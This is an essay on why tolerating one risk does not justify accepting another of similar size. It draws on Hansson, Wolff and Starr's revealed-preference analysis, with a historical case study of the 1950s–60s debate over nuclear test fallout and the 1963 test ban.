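# Why tolerating one catastrophic risk does not license another

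## The argument from one accepted risk to another

Risk comparison means judging one danger by setting it beside a more familiar one. A regulator may compare a new pesticide with an old one, and a doctor may tell a nervous patient that the operation is safer than the drive to the hospital. Such comparisons help people grasp small probabilities, but people also use them to argue that society should accept a new danger because it already lives with one at least as big. Defenders of chemicals and nuclear power have argued this way for decades. More recently, people have argued that because humanity carries on under the threat of nuclear war and pandemics, it can put up with a risk of similar size from artificial intelligence (AI).

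Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Society accepts risk X.
2. Risk Y is no larger than risk X.
3. So society should accept risk Y.

X is the comparator, the already tolerated risk against which somebody measures the new one.

In *Fallacies of risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) catalogued ten mistakes of reasoning that he found common in public debates on risk. He lists this one first and calls it the sheer size fallacy. (In his version Y is smaller than X, but the objection is the same if they are equal.) In the long extract that the climate scientist Judith Curry posted on her blog, Hansson imagines somebody telling the public to accept exposure to a chemical because lightning poses a greater risk. But nobody has a choice between the chemical and the lightning, which will kill as many people whether or not the chemical goes on sale. A comparison guides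 a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision, so a pesticide should be compared with another pesticide, or with some way of protecting the crop without one. Hansson adds that people seldom accept a risk by itself. They accept it as part of a package that includes its benefits and whatever else bears on the choice.

For example, after a terrorist attack, commentators often compare the deaths with those of people who slip and die in the bathtub, implying that the public should stop worrying. The business journalist Justin Fox calls this "The Bathtub Fallacy", according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

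Hansson's list also includes a converse sheer size fallacy, in which someone argues that because society rejects X, and Y is no smaller than X, society should reject Y. This uses a strict standard from one field to condemn a new risk in another. *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, a study of safety standards for software and hardware by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, mentions professional boxing and public transport, which together show the error in both directions. Society allows both, but it would never accept buses that injured passengers at the rate at which boxers get hurt. The tolerance for boxing doesn't entitle a bus company to injure people, and the strict standard for buses doesn't show that boxing ought to stop. Anyone who thinks it should stop needs a reason that has to do with boxing.

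### Tolerated and acceptable

The word "accept" changes meaning over the course of the argument, from what people do in the first line to what they ought to do in the last. Here, a *tolerated* risk is one that people live with, whether or not they chose it or would endorse it on reflection. An *acceptable* risk is one that people are justified in imposing or running, all things considered.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, surveyed the limits that people have proposed for deadly risks. He found that the usual figures were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that hardly anyone proposed a limit above 1 in 10,000. He warned that he was reporting the levels at which people accept deadly risks, "as distinguished from" the levels that are acceptable.

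People can also tolerate a risk because they don't know it exists. As a rule of thumb, Hansson writes, studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect a hazard only if it raises the existing rate of a disease by about a tenth or more. The lifetime risk of dying from a common illness such as coronary disease is around 10 per cent. A substance could therefore add about one death for every hundred people exposed, and the increase could still be indistinguishable from random variation. A society that lived with such a substance for fifty years would have tolerated the risk without anyone judging whether it was acceptable.

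Even when a public does judge a risk, its judgement may rest on a mistake. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Johnsen and colleagues point out that the standard gives little guidance on how to make that judgement well. They grant that majority opinion is a fair way to decide which risks the public will accept, provided the majority understands the danger correctly, but they think it often doesn't.

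### Four missing premises

As it stands, then, the argument has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. Four further premises would close it:

- Society was right to accept X.
- Size was the only ground for accepting X.
- X is a fair choice of comparator.
- Accepting X left room for Y.

Risk Y passes the same test as risk X if the test was sound, X passed it, it was based only on the size of the risk, Y is comparable in size to X, and the two risks together are still tolerable. People who use this argument rarely state any of these premises, and each can be false even when the others are true.

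Society may later decide that it was wrong to accept a risk. Johnsen and colleagues note, for example, that people judged the burning of coal and oil differently once they understood its long-term effects. Anyone who had earlier defended a new source of pollution as no worse than coal would have been relying on a judgment that turned out to be mistaken.

The claim that a risk was accepted only because of its size is false even more often. British safety regulation, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, shows why. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks at work, sorts risks of death into three bands. Some are too high to allow, and some are so low that they need no special measures. In the wide band between them, the employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing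 the cost of a safety measure with the value of preventing the deaths it would avert.

Wolff describes a machine that kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators each year. A factory with 1,000 operators should expect 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years. A modification would halve that figure, saving half a life over the ten years that the machines remain in use. At roughly £1 million for each death prevented, the factory must fit the modification if it costs less than £500,000. If the modification would cost one factory £400,000 and another, with the same machines and number of operators, £600,000, the first must fit it and the second need not, even though their workers run the same risk. An outsider who knew only that the second factory lawfully runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 would therefore know very little about whether some other risk of 1 in 10,000 should be tolerated.

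Comparing two risks fairly first requires a fair measure of risk. Risk analysts often use the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Both come to one expected death, but the first risk is a hundred times smaller by probability and a hundred times larger by the number of people killed. Anyone who claims that Y is "no larger" than X has picked one of these measures, often without saying so.

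Society tolerates risks of every size, so people can choose a comparator that suits their conclusion. Hansson cites evidence that smoking has up to a 50 per cent chance of shortening a smoker's life, and almost any risk looks modest beside that. A critic of the same technology can choose an industry with very strict limits and get the opposite answer. The reason for choosing X wouldn't matter if somebody could prove that society was right to accept X for its size alone, and with room to spare. In practice, people seldom prove these things. They offer the precedent as evidence for them, and a precedent selected to suit the conclusion is poor evidence.

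### How small risks add up

Whether accepting X leaves room for Y is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that X has a probability p of happening this year and that Y has a probability q. Suppose too that they are independent, which means that the occurrence of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that X does not happen is 1 − p, and the chance that Y does not happen is 1 − q. Because the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is the product:

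(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + pq

The chance that at least one of them happens is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p − q + pq) = p + q − pq

The term pq is the chance that both happen in the same year. Adding p and q counts that case twice, once under X and once under Y, so it is subtracted once. Simple addition is a close approximation only when the probabilities are small. If p and q are each 1 in 1,000, pq is one in a million, and the total is 0.001999, against 0.002 from simple addition. If p and q are each one half, the total is 0.75, but addition gives 1.

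Adding Y to X therefore roughly doubles the danger if the two are equal and small. One doubling of a very small risk may not trouble anybody. But the sheer size argument can be used again and again, since every risk that it gets accepted becomes a precedent for the next. Take a hundred independent risks, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of a year with no disaster is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.905. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.5 per cent a year, a little under the 10 per cent that addition would give. If the risks stay the same from year to year, the chance of at least one disaster within a decade is about 63 per cent. Each of the hundred was no larger than the one before it, and the argument approved them all. At no step did anybody have to look at the total. (Some regulators do look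 at it, by means of a risk budget, a limit on total risk that they divide among its sources.)

Real risks are often not independent, and Hansson explains how easily the assumption of independence goes wrong. In one example, an accident occurs only if two safety valves both fail, and each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 250,000 (Hansson's text has 1 in 25,000, evidently a slip). But poor maintenance could ruin both valves, or a fire could overheat both, so the true chance is higher, by an amount nobody can fully calculate.

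A shared cause of this kind makes it more likely that both disasters strike together, which makes the chance of at least one somewhat lower than p + q − pq, though never lower than the larger of the two risks. The situation is worse if Y makes X itself more likely, because the p in the sum is then higher than the figure society accepted. A new technology may also lower some other danger, and the sum should include that reduction.

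Expected deaths are simpler because they add up whether or not the risks are independent. In Hansson's example, an operation carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 per cent chance of an accident that kills one. The total is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths, and the presence of one risk does not reduce the expected deaths from the other.

### The appeal to consistency

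The best defence of the argument is that consistency requires treating similar risks alike, so a society that calmly accepts one risk while refusing another of the same size is being arbitrary. This defence does not rely on the idea that accepting X proves anything by itself about Y.

Arbitrariness of this sort can lead to more deaths. Wolff calls this "the irrationality argument" and illustrates it with British transport. When he wrote, train accidents killed about six passengers a year, while around 3,500 people died on the roads, some 2,000 of them in cars. Yet the railways had spent about £585 million on equipment to reduce the chance of a train passing a red light and hitting another, or between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. A more ambitious system under discussion would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or nearly £100 million for each passenger saved. There were indications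 that the money already spent could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads. After a derailment at Hatfield killed four people, the industry imposed speed limits across the network, the timetable collapsed, and passengers switched to their cars. By one estimate, whose source Wolff could not trace, this may have caused as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

This is a strong argument, and it requires anyone who treats two equal risks differently to give a reason. But it doesn't show that society should accept Y. If X and Y are the same size, consistency rules out only accepting X and rejecting Y without being able to explain why. Society could still accept both risks, reject both, or treat them differently and name a relevant difference.

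The discovery that Y is as dangerous as X may be as much a reason to reconsider X as to accept Y. People who argue from the size of the risks alone overlook this and accept both. Road deaths are a common comparison, but some governments have adopted Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries in road traffic. The reasoning behind it, as Johnsen and colleagues describe it, is that no benefit to society can make up for the loss of a life. A government that holds this view tolerates thousands of road deaths for now but regards none of them as acceptable, so it would be odd to cite those deaths to it as a precedent for accepting another risk.

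The more common response is to name a relevant difference between the two risks. The most familiar difference is benefit, since people put up with cars because cars get them to work. Consent is another, and it explains much of the contrast between the boxer and the bus passenger. But consent can't be an absolute requirement. Hansson observes that if everybody could veto every risk that others imposed on them, one neighbour could forbid another to drive, the other could forbid the first to heat a house with coal, and nobody could do anything.

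It also matters who bears the harm. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the total damage to health. The people who live next to it suffer all of the damage and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. Hansson argues that one has to justify exposing these particular people to the risk, and not only show that the risk is acceptable in general. He also imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. Sending in the only competent repairman would mean a 90 per cent chance of killing him, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Hansson holds that a rational person may vent the gas to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. This is hard to accept, since ten neighbours would be expected to die. But even for someone who would send the repairman in, the example shows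 that two options can differ morally in ways that a count of deaths leaves out.

Other cases differ in whether the harm can be undone. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common kind and will in time replace it everywhere. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to introduce the worm even after tests had resolved every specific worry, because a disturbed ecosystem may never recover and the worm's effects have no limit in space or time. A new bridge could also have unforeseen effects, but bridges are familiar and stay in one place.

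Wolff adds another factor, the cause of the harm. A fatal house fire may start because a rodent gnawed through a wire, an electrician was careless, or somebody set the house alight. The deaths are equally terrible, but a society may still decide to tackle arson first, even if spending the same money on wiring would save more lives. Whether that is irrational depends on what safety policy is for. If its only purpose is to prevent as many deaths as possible, the irrationality argument succeeds. If the public also wants it to root out malice or relieve fear, the comparison has to include those aims.

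The danger with this reply is that people can pick a difference to suit a conclusion, just as they can pick a comparator. Fear is the least convincing difference, at least when it rests on a mistake. In a survey that Wolff cites, about 1,000 people guessed how many passengers die each year in British railway accidents, and the average answer, leaving out the extremes, was 99. That is about sixteen times too high, which is a reason to give the public better information before it is a reason to install new signalling. Wolff is pessimistic about changing people's minds this way, and he may be right, but that wouldn't make the two risks any less alike. A sensible test is whether the person who names a difference would stand by it in other cases, including those where it counted against them.

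Hansson rejects the demand for uniformity more bluntly, calling it a "technocratic dream" to apply the same standard to breast screening, workplaces, railways and chemicals. He argues that each is bound up with other matters that a single calculation would miss. He is right that railway safety is also a question of how people travel, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the same money might have saved ten times as many people on the roads. Someone who prefers to spend it on the railways still has to explain what the country gets in exchange for those lives.

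There is a further reason to apply one standard to risks that occur often and kill a few people at a time, which is that chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson gives the example of a region that can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, the rule that minimises expected deaths will almost certainly minimise actual deaths too. This works better the more decisions a society brings under the rule. But Hansson sees an absolute limit, because chance would not even out for some extreme events, such as a nuclear war, even if every human decision followed the rule. Someone who argues from road or railway safety to a catastrophic risk therefore needs another reason for treating the two alike, since the catastrophic risk cannot be averaged over many accidents.

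## Fallout from bomb tests compared with natural radiation, 1957 to 1963

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, spreading radioactive material, or fallout, around the world. Many people feared that it would cause cancer and birth defects. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, responded by comparing fallout with more familiar sources of radiation. In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955), its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wrote that all the tests so far had given the average American about as much radiation as one chest X-ray.

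A fuller version followed in April 1957, when Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, wrote an open letter replying to an appeal for an end to testing by Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate. Libby (1957) admitted some risk, but called it "extremely small compared with other risks which persons everywhere take". Fallout outside the body gave Americans between 0.001 and 0.005 roentgens a year (the roentgen is a unit of radiation dose). Cosmic rays and natural radioactivity gave them 0.15, so fallout added between 0.7 and 3 per cent. In some countries, living in a brick house rather than a wooden one might add 0.04 roentgens a year. The dose to children's bones from strontium-90, a radioactive metal in fallout, was about the same as the extra dose they would get from cosmic rays by moving from a beach to the top of a hill a few hundred feet high.

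Libby offered the comparison partly as evidence that fallout was safe. He reasoned that if radiation at these levels did much harm, bone cancer and leukaemia should be more common at high altitudes or on soils rich in uranium. The available records showed no obvious increase, though he acknowledged that they were often poor. By Hansson's rule of thumb, even good records could easily have failed to show a small increase.

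But Libby also used the comparison to argue that people should put up with fallout. "We accept risk as payment for our pleasures, our comforts, and our material progress," he wrote. Cosmic rays are as poor a precedent for tolerating fallout as the lightning in Hansson's example, because fallout adds to the natural dose. The brick house is a better comparison, because people can build with wood instead. But few people knew that bricks were radioactive, so choosing brick shows only that they tolerated the risk.

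Scientists outside the government largely agreed that fallout was a small fraction of natural radiation. The Pugwash Conference (1957), an international meeting of scientists on nuclear dangers, judged the hazard small compared with natural ones, but called for close attention to it because some areas might receive far more fallout than average. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in its newsletter that people who valued the tests tended to present the hazard as "negligible", while those who wanted a treaty to stop them found the same data "alarming".

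### Sakharov's calculation

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, set out to estimate the number of victims of nuclear testing. His 1958 paper, *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, concentrated on carbon-14, a form of carbon that takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. A one-megaton explosion, which has the energy of a million tons of TNT, releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14. A hydrogen bomb that gets all its energy from fusion releases nearly the same number of neutrons. Supporters of testing called such a bomb "clean" because it would avoid the radioactive debris of fission, but it would still produce carbon-14.

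Sakharov next had to work out how much of this carbon would decay inside people. Tracing its path through the air, the oceans and all living things would have been very hard, so he used natural carbon-14 instead. Cosmic rays have produced it for so long that production and decay are in balance. He knew roughly how many atoms cosmic rays make each second and how many decay each second in a gram of ordinary carbon. He divided the second figure by the first to get the average contribution of each new atom, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram of carbon. A megaton would therefore cause about 4.5 million decays in every gram, spread over thousands of years. He used the energy of each decay and the share of carbon in the body to convert this into a dose of 0.00075 roentgens.

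A person who lived through the whole period would receive a dose of 0.00075 roentgens. Successive generations share this dose, but the total is the same. Sakharov assumed that the world's population would average 30 billion over the next few thousand years, so the total dose was 30 billion times 0.00075, or 22.5 million roentgens.

To turn the dose into victims, he needed a figure for the harm done by each roentgen. About 2 per cent of births involved a hereditary disease, and he attributed 5 per cent of those cases to natural radiation, which came to about 10 roentgens in a lifetime. That gave 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or one case for every 10,000 roentgens. He thought that cancer, weakened immunity and other effects would at least triple the number. The full sum for carbon-14 is therefore:

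30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.0003 = 6,750

Sakharov rounded during his calculation and estimated 6,600 victims per megaton. Strontium and caesium in the fallout added about half as many again, for a total of roughly 10,000 per megaton. He estimated that tests up to that time totalled 50 megatons, which implied 500,000 victims.

The multiplication works only if harm is strictly proportional to dose, with no threshold below which radiation is harmless. On that assumption, one roentgen divided among a thousand people causes as many illnesses, on average, as one roentgen given to a single person.

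### A small fraction and a small number

By Sakharov's figures, carbon-14 from the first 50 megatons would add about 0.0003 roentgens to a person's dose over a 60-year life. Natural radiation supplies 10 roentgens, so the increase is about one part in 35,000. The 330,000 victims of this carbon would be spread over some 8,000 years, or about 40 a year among 30 billion people. Any one person's chance of becoming a victim in a given year would be about 1 in 750 million.

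The risk to that person is negligible by almost any standard, but the total is 330,000 people. Both can be true because Libby's kind of percentage divides one person's extra dose by their natural dose, so it stays the same whether the fallout reaches a single village or every human being for 8,000 years. Working out how many people the tests would harm also requires knowing how many were exposed and for how long.

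Natural radiation may itself do a great deal of harm. In a talk to Caltech alumni, the chemist Linus Pauling (1959) said that geneticists blamed radiation for about a tenth of hereditary defects. Natural carbon-14 supplied about 1 per cent of background radiation, so by his reckoning it caused about one hereditary defect in a thousand. That included about six of the roughly 6,000 children born each year with one form of dwarfism. He said that nobody could do anything about those six cases, but governments could stop making more carbon-14.

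Pauling estimated the eventual harm from the carbon-14 that 150 megatons of tests had already produced. He set his figures beside those of three scientists in the Commission's own Division of Biology and Medicine, John Totter, M. R. Zelle and H. Hollister:

| Eventual harm | Pauling | Commission scientists, as he reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Children with gross physical or mental defects | 275,000 | 100,000 |
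| Stillbirths and childhood deaths | 850,000 | 380,000 |
| Embryonic and neonatal deaths | 2,125,000 | 900,000 |

Some deaths appear in more than one row. Pauling summarized the difference as about two million victims by his estimate and one million by that of scientists inside the Commission. If he reported their estimate fairly, they expected a toll of the same order as he did, though he was the Commission's best-known critic.

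A public statement by the Commission could describe the risk in both ways at once. Charles Dunham, who headed the same division, told a congressional hearing in May 1959 that fission products from past tests might cause 500 "greater or lesser tragedies" a year in the United States for 30 years. That makes 15,000 cases of cancer, stillbirth, hereditary defect and the like. N.Z. Press Association's *Effect of Fallout* reports that he also said there was "no cause for alarm". Someone could consistently believe both only by holding that the tests were worth 15,000 tragedies, which is a claim about their benefits.

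### Road deaths and other costs of progress

At the end of his article, Sakharov addressed two arguments in defence of the tests. One was that cosmic rays gave a larger dose than fallout. He replied that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the death rate of the twentieth century, and that this did not make war normal. This is a good reply, because anyone who thinks a small percentage excuses the tests has to explain why a larger percentage doesn't excuse the wars.

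The other argument was that progress had always killed people, and its defenders often mentioned cars. Sakharov answered that cars raise living standards and kill only when somebody is careless, in which case the law holds that person responsible. The suffering from a bomb test follows inevitably from the explosion. Nobody could punish the crime, because nobody could prove that radiation had caused any particular death, and future generations had no defence against the radiation.

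Sakharov's reply is less convincing. A government that lets millions of people drive can predict the number of road deaths fairly well, so those deaths follow from driving about as surely as cancers would follow from fallout. Deaths from coal smoke are just as hard to trace to their cause, so Sakharov would have had to condemn coal smoke as well or find some further difference. His remark about living standards assumes that the tests brought no comparable benefit, which Libby denied.

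His point about who suffers is stronger. Most motorists and pedestrians live in a country that cars have made richer, and they have some say in its traffic laws. A farmer in a neutral country had no say in the American or Soviet test programmes, and neither did a child who would be born in a thousand years. Unless the tests helped prevent a nuclear war, these people got nothing in return for the risk.

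### Doubts about low doses

In the late 1950s scientists had little direct evidence about the effects of doses as small as those from fallout. The geneticist Edward Lewis had found that leukaemia rose in proportion to dose in several groups, including survivors of the atomic bombs. But he had only one small set of data for doses below about 100 roentgens, so there could still have been a threshold below which radiation does no harm. If there is one, and everybody stayed below it despite the fallout, the fallout harmed nobody. Because fallout adds to the dose people already get from nature, the threshold would have to be higher than that natural dose.

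Most later estimates still assume that harm is proportional to dose. Frank von Hippel's *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022) repeats Sakharov's calculation with modern figures. Atmospheric tests had a total yield of 440 megatons by the time of the last one in 1980. A United Nations scientific committee put the total dose from the resulting carbon-14 at 26 million person-sieverts (a sievert is roughly 100 roentgens), assuming a future population of 10 billion. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that each sievert carries a 5 to 20 per cent chance of causing cancer. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses, about half of them fatal at the survival rates of the time. Sakharov's estimate for carbon-14, scaled up to 440 megatons, is about 3 million.

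The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many people as the UN committee did and a much lower risk of cancer, and these differences roughly cancelled out. He also underestimated the total yield of the tests up to the end of 1957, which was about 95 megatons, but this doesn't affect his figure per megaton. Both he and the committee left out the burning of fossil fuels, which dilutes carbon-14 with ordinary carbon and so reduces the dose.

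The evidence for hereditary harm has held up less well. The National Academies found no demonstrable genetic effects among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the population researchers have studied most closely. That casts more doubt on Pauling's figures, which count only defects and early deaths, than on von Hippel's estimate for cancer. Nobody will be able to check either against death records because, as von Hippel accepts, the extra illnesses will be indistinguishable from the far larger number with other causes. Most of the extra illnesses have yet to occur, since about 90 per cent of the dose from carbon-14 will arrive after 2050.

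### The security argument

Libby's better argument was that stopping the tests would be more dangerous than continuing them. He asked Schweitzer to weigh the small risk from fallout against the "terrible risk" of abandoning the defence effort. President John F. Kennedy made a similar argument in March 1962, when he announced that the United States would resume atmospheric tests after a pause of more than three years. The Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the previous autumn with more than 40 tests. Kennedy said in the address, released by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the new American series would have about 1 per cent of the effects of natural radiation. He regretted putting "even one additional individual's health" at risk, but thought that falling behind in nuclear strength would endanger hundreds of millions of lives.

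This argument compares alternatives within the same decision, as Hansson says a comparison should, and it could justify the tests even if Sakharov's figures were right. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers exploded 264 megatons. At Sakharov's 10,000 victims per megaton, that gives about 2.6 million victims. Kennedy later said that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million people. If the tests lowered the chance of such a war by one percentage point, they would on average have saved slightly more people than they killed, even counting every victim as a death.

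It was uncertain whether the tests lowered the danger of war at all. Sakharov expected an end to testing to reduce that danger by easing international tension. A general case for testing also did not justify every test. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, an online account of Sakharov's life at sakharov.space, describes how in 1962 he tried to stop the Soviet Union from testing two nearly identical bombs from rival design centres. Officials secretly moved the second test forward so that he could not interfere.

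The case also depended on what the Soviet Union would do. In 1962 Kennedy was comparing American tests with the Soviet Union continuing to test alone. By the following summer the two governments had agreed to stop together, and Kennedy (1963) argued in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that this would make the United States safer than unrestricted testing would.

### The test ban of 1963

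The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. When Kennedy recommended it to the public in July 1963, he rejected the comparison he had used 16 months earlier. He said the number of children with cancer might look small compared with natural hazards, but "this is not a natural health hazard, and it is not a statistical ...". He added that the tests polluted the air of every nation without its consent.

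Fear of fallout was only part of the reason for the treaty. Kennedy listed it second of four reasons, and the others were reducing tension, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and slowing the arms race. Years of protests had not prevented the enormous tests of 1961 and 1962. Von Hippel credits the treaty to both the protests and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to war.

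Negotiators also had to agree on how to detect violations. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. Sakharov urged his government to leave underground tests out of the ban, and this time it took his advice. Concern about fallout probably made that compromise easier to accept, because a partial ban would remove most of the fallout even if weapons development continued underground. That concern was not enough to persuade France or China, which continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

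## Whether tolerance shows that a risk is acceptable: Starr in 1969 and the Space Shuttle in 1986

Libby wrote that people accept risk in exchange for comfort and progress, but he did not estimate how much risk they accept or how much comfort they want in return. Twelve years later Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate both from accident records. His paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), is the most systematic defence of the idea that the risks people tolerate show which risks are acceptable.

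Economists call this method revealed preference. They can estimate how much people value a garden, for example, by looking at how much extra they pay for a house that has one, instead of asking them. Starr treated safety in the same way. He believed that society had reached "acceptable balances" between the benefits and the costs of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, the fact that society accepts a risk is a reason to think that it was right to accept it, which is the first of the four premises missing from the argument.

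### Starr's figures

Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. For skiing or flying, only the hours on the slopes or in the air count, but people are exposed to disease all the time, so every hour of the year counts. Roughly one American in a hundred died of disease each year. Dividing 0.01 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about one death per million hours of life.

This makes it possible to compare an hour of one activity with an hour of another, but it can hide large differences in a person's yearly risk. At one death per million hours, somebody who skis for 20 hours a year has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying on the slopes that year. Somebody who never leaves their home next to a factory that is equally dangerous per hour has about a 1 in 114 chance of being killed by it in a year.

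Starr measured benefits in dollars per person. For a voluntary activity such as hunting, he used the amount the average participant spent on it. For an involuntary one, he estimated how much it added to the average person's income. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones.

Starr pointed out three patterns, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes in full. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. As cars became safer, for example, more people travelled in them, until the risk levelled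 off slightly below that of disease.

If these patterns were reliable, a government could estimate the benefit of a new technology, check whether people would be exposed to it voluntarily, and read the acceptable risk off a graph.

### Reworking the data

In a research project for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen repeated Starr's analysis using his data and found that the results depended heavily on how one handled the data.

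Part of Starr's evidence for the third-power rule came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen pointed out that a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still expect to be paid. They put that wage at about $2 an hour and counted only the pay above it as compensation for danger. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay, rather than to its third power. Large coal mines also generally paid more than small ones, even though the small ones had more accidents, suggesting that wages depended on more than danger.

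The data did not support Starr's two curves either. In the best fit for voluntary activities, risk was proportional to benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily, since nobody benefits from a natural hazard. Without it, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit. Doubling the benefit would multiply the tolerated risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones, whereas Starr's rule gives 8 for both. The new curves also crossed, so a single figure such as 1,000 could not describe the gap between them.

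Some of the points were doubtful. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, based on how much national income might be lost without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person in their figures. They didn't claim that the lower figure was correct. But under a third-power rule, a benefit ten times smaller justifies a risk 1,000 times smaller. A debatable choice about how to value electricity can therefore change the justified risk by as much as the whole difference Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

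People may still tolerate more danger when they choose it and get more out of it. Otway and Cohen thought that control over a risk, and the chance to avoid it, mattered a good deal. But they rejected the mathematics, which other people had begun to cite as if it were a law of human behaviour.

Starr was more cautious than some of his readers. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticised him in a newspaper column for using the deaths caused by conventional power stations as a safety target for nuclear ones. In a letter from UCLA in January 1970, Starr replied that he had not tried to "establish or advocate social value criteria", but to describe the balance that society strikes in practice. On power stations, he argued that a company with an expensive plant to protect may need it to be safer than the public would demand.

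This is a fair defence, but it gives up the most ambitious use of his paper. A government can't infer what it should do from a description of what society does unless society has struck the balance well. Starr sometimes suggested that it had. Discussing how risk had fallen as more people took part in an activity, he wrote that the present level probably represented "a true societal judgement" on acceptability.

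### What the method takes for granted

A death rate can show that people judged a risk acceptable only if they knew about it, which rules out hazards like Hansson's undetected substance. People who do know about a risk decide based on how dangerous they think it is, and Otway and Cohen note that accident records can't show what people believed at the time.

For tolerance to show that a risk is acceptable, people must also have been able to avoid the risk without great hardship. Suppose a man works in a dangerous mine because it is the only employer in town. His decision shows that he prefers the mine to having no income. If a safer factory opens nearby and pays the same, he may leave, even though the mine is no more dangerous and his feelings about danger haven't changed. The death rate he tolerated in the mine therefore depended on his lack of other options as much as on his tolerance for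 risk.

Finally, society must have had time to notice the harm and correct it. Trial and error works well for a machine that cuts off fingers, but badly for a dust that causes cancer thirty years later, because by then a whole generation of workers has breathed it. Governments also correct harms unevenly. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason* (1990), observe that regulators tend to deal with each risk as it comes to their attention, without relating it to the overall level of risk. Present risk levels may therefore reflect which dangers happened to make the news.

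Even when all three conditions hold, it can be hard to tell what people were choosing. While car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold. Otway and Cohen suggest that many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car, not because driving had become safe enough. *Note on Starr's analysis*, a page among Lederberg's papers, mentions the thrill of danger. For some climbers, the risk is part of the appeal, so it makes little sense to treat it only as a drawback. The page also raises the question of how broadly to define an activity, such as whether to lump all knives together. This matters because an average for all driving is a poor measure of the risk people accept when they drive drunk at night.

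### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking people whether they found current risks acceptable. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, they recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants rated the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They also said how much safer each one would have to be to become acceptable, or how much more dangerous it could be and still be acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that was not worth the cost of reducing further.

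The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's benefits and its current risk. If society had already found the right balance by trial and error, one would expect them to approve of current risks and to see the more dangerous activities as more beneficial.

But the study supported Starr in one respect. The levels of risk that participants said they would accept were higher when the benefits were greater. They seem to have wanted roughly the trade-off he described, without believing that society had achieved it.

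A sample of 76 civic-minded Americans can't represent the whole country. It is also easier to tell a researcher that cars should be safer than to pay for a safer car, even when the instructions mention cost. Otway and Cohen see a real advantage in Starr's approach because it uses decisions that people actually made. Participants may also have misjudged the risks, like the people in Wolff's survey who greatly overestimated railway deaths. These are good reasons not to replace accident statistics with opinion polls, but they don't support the claim that people endorse current levels of risk, because many participants said they didn't.

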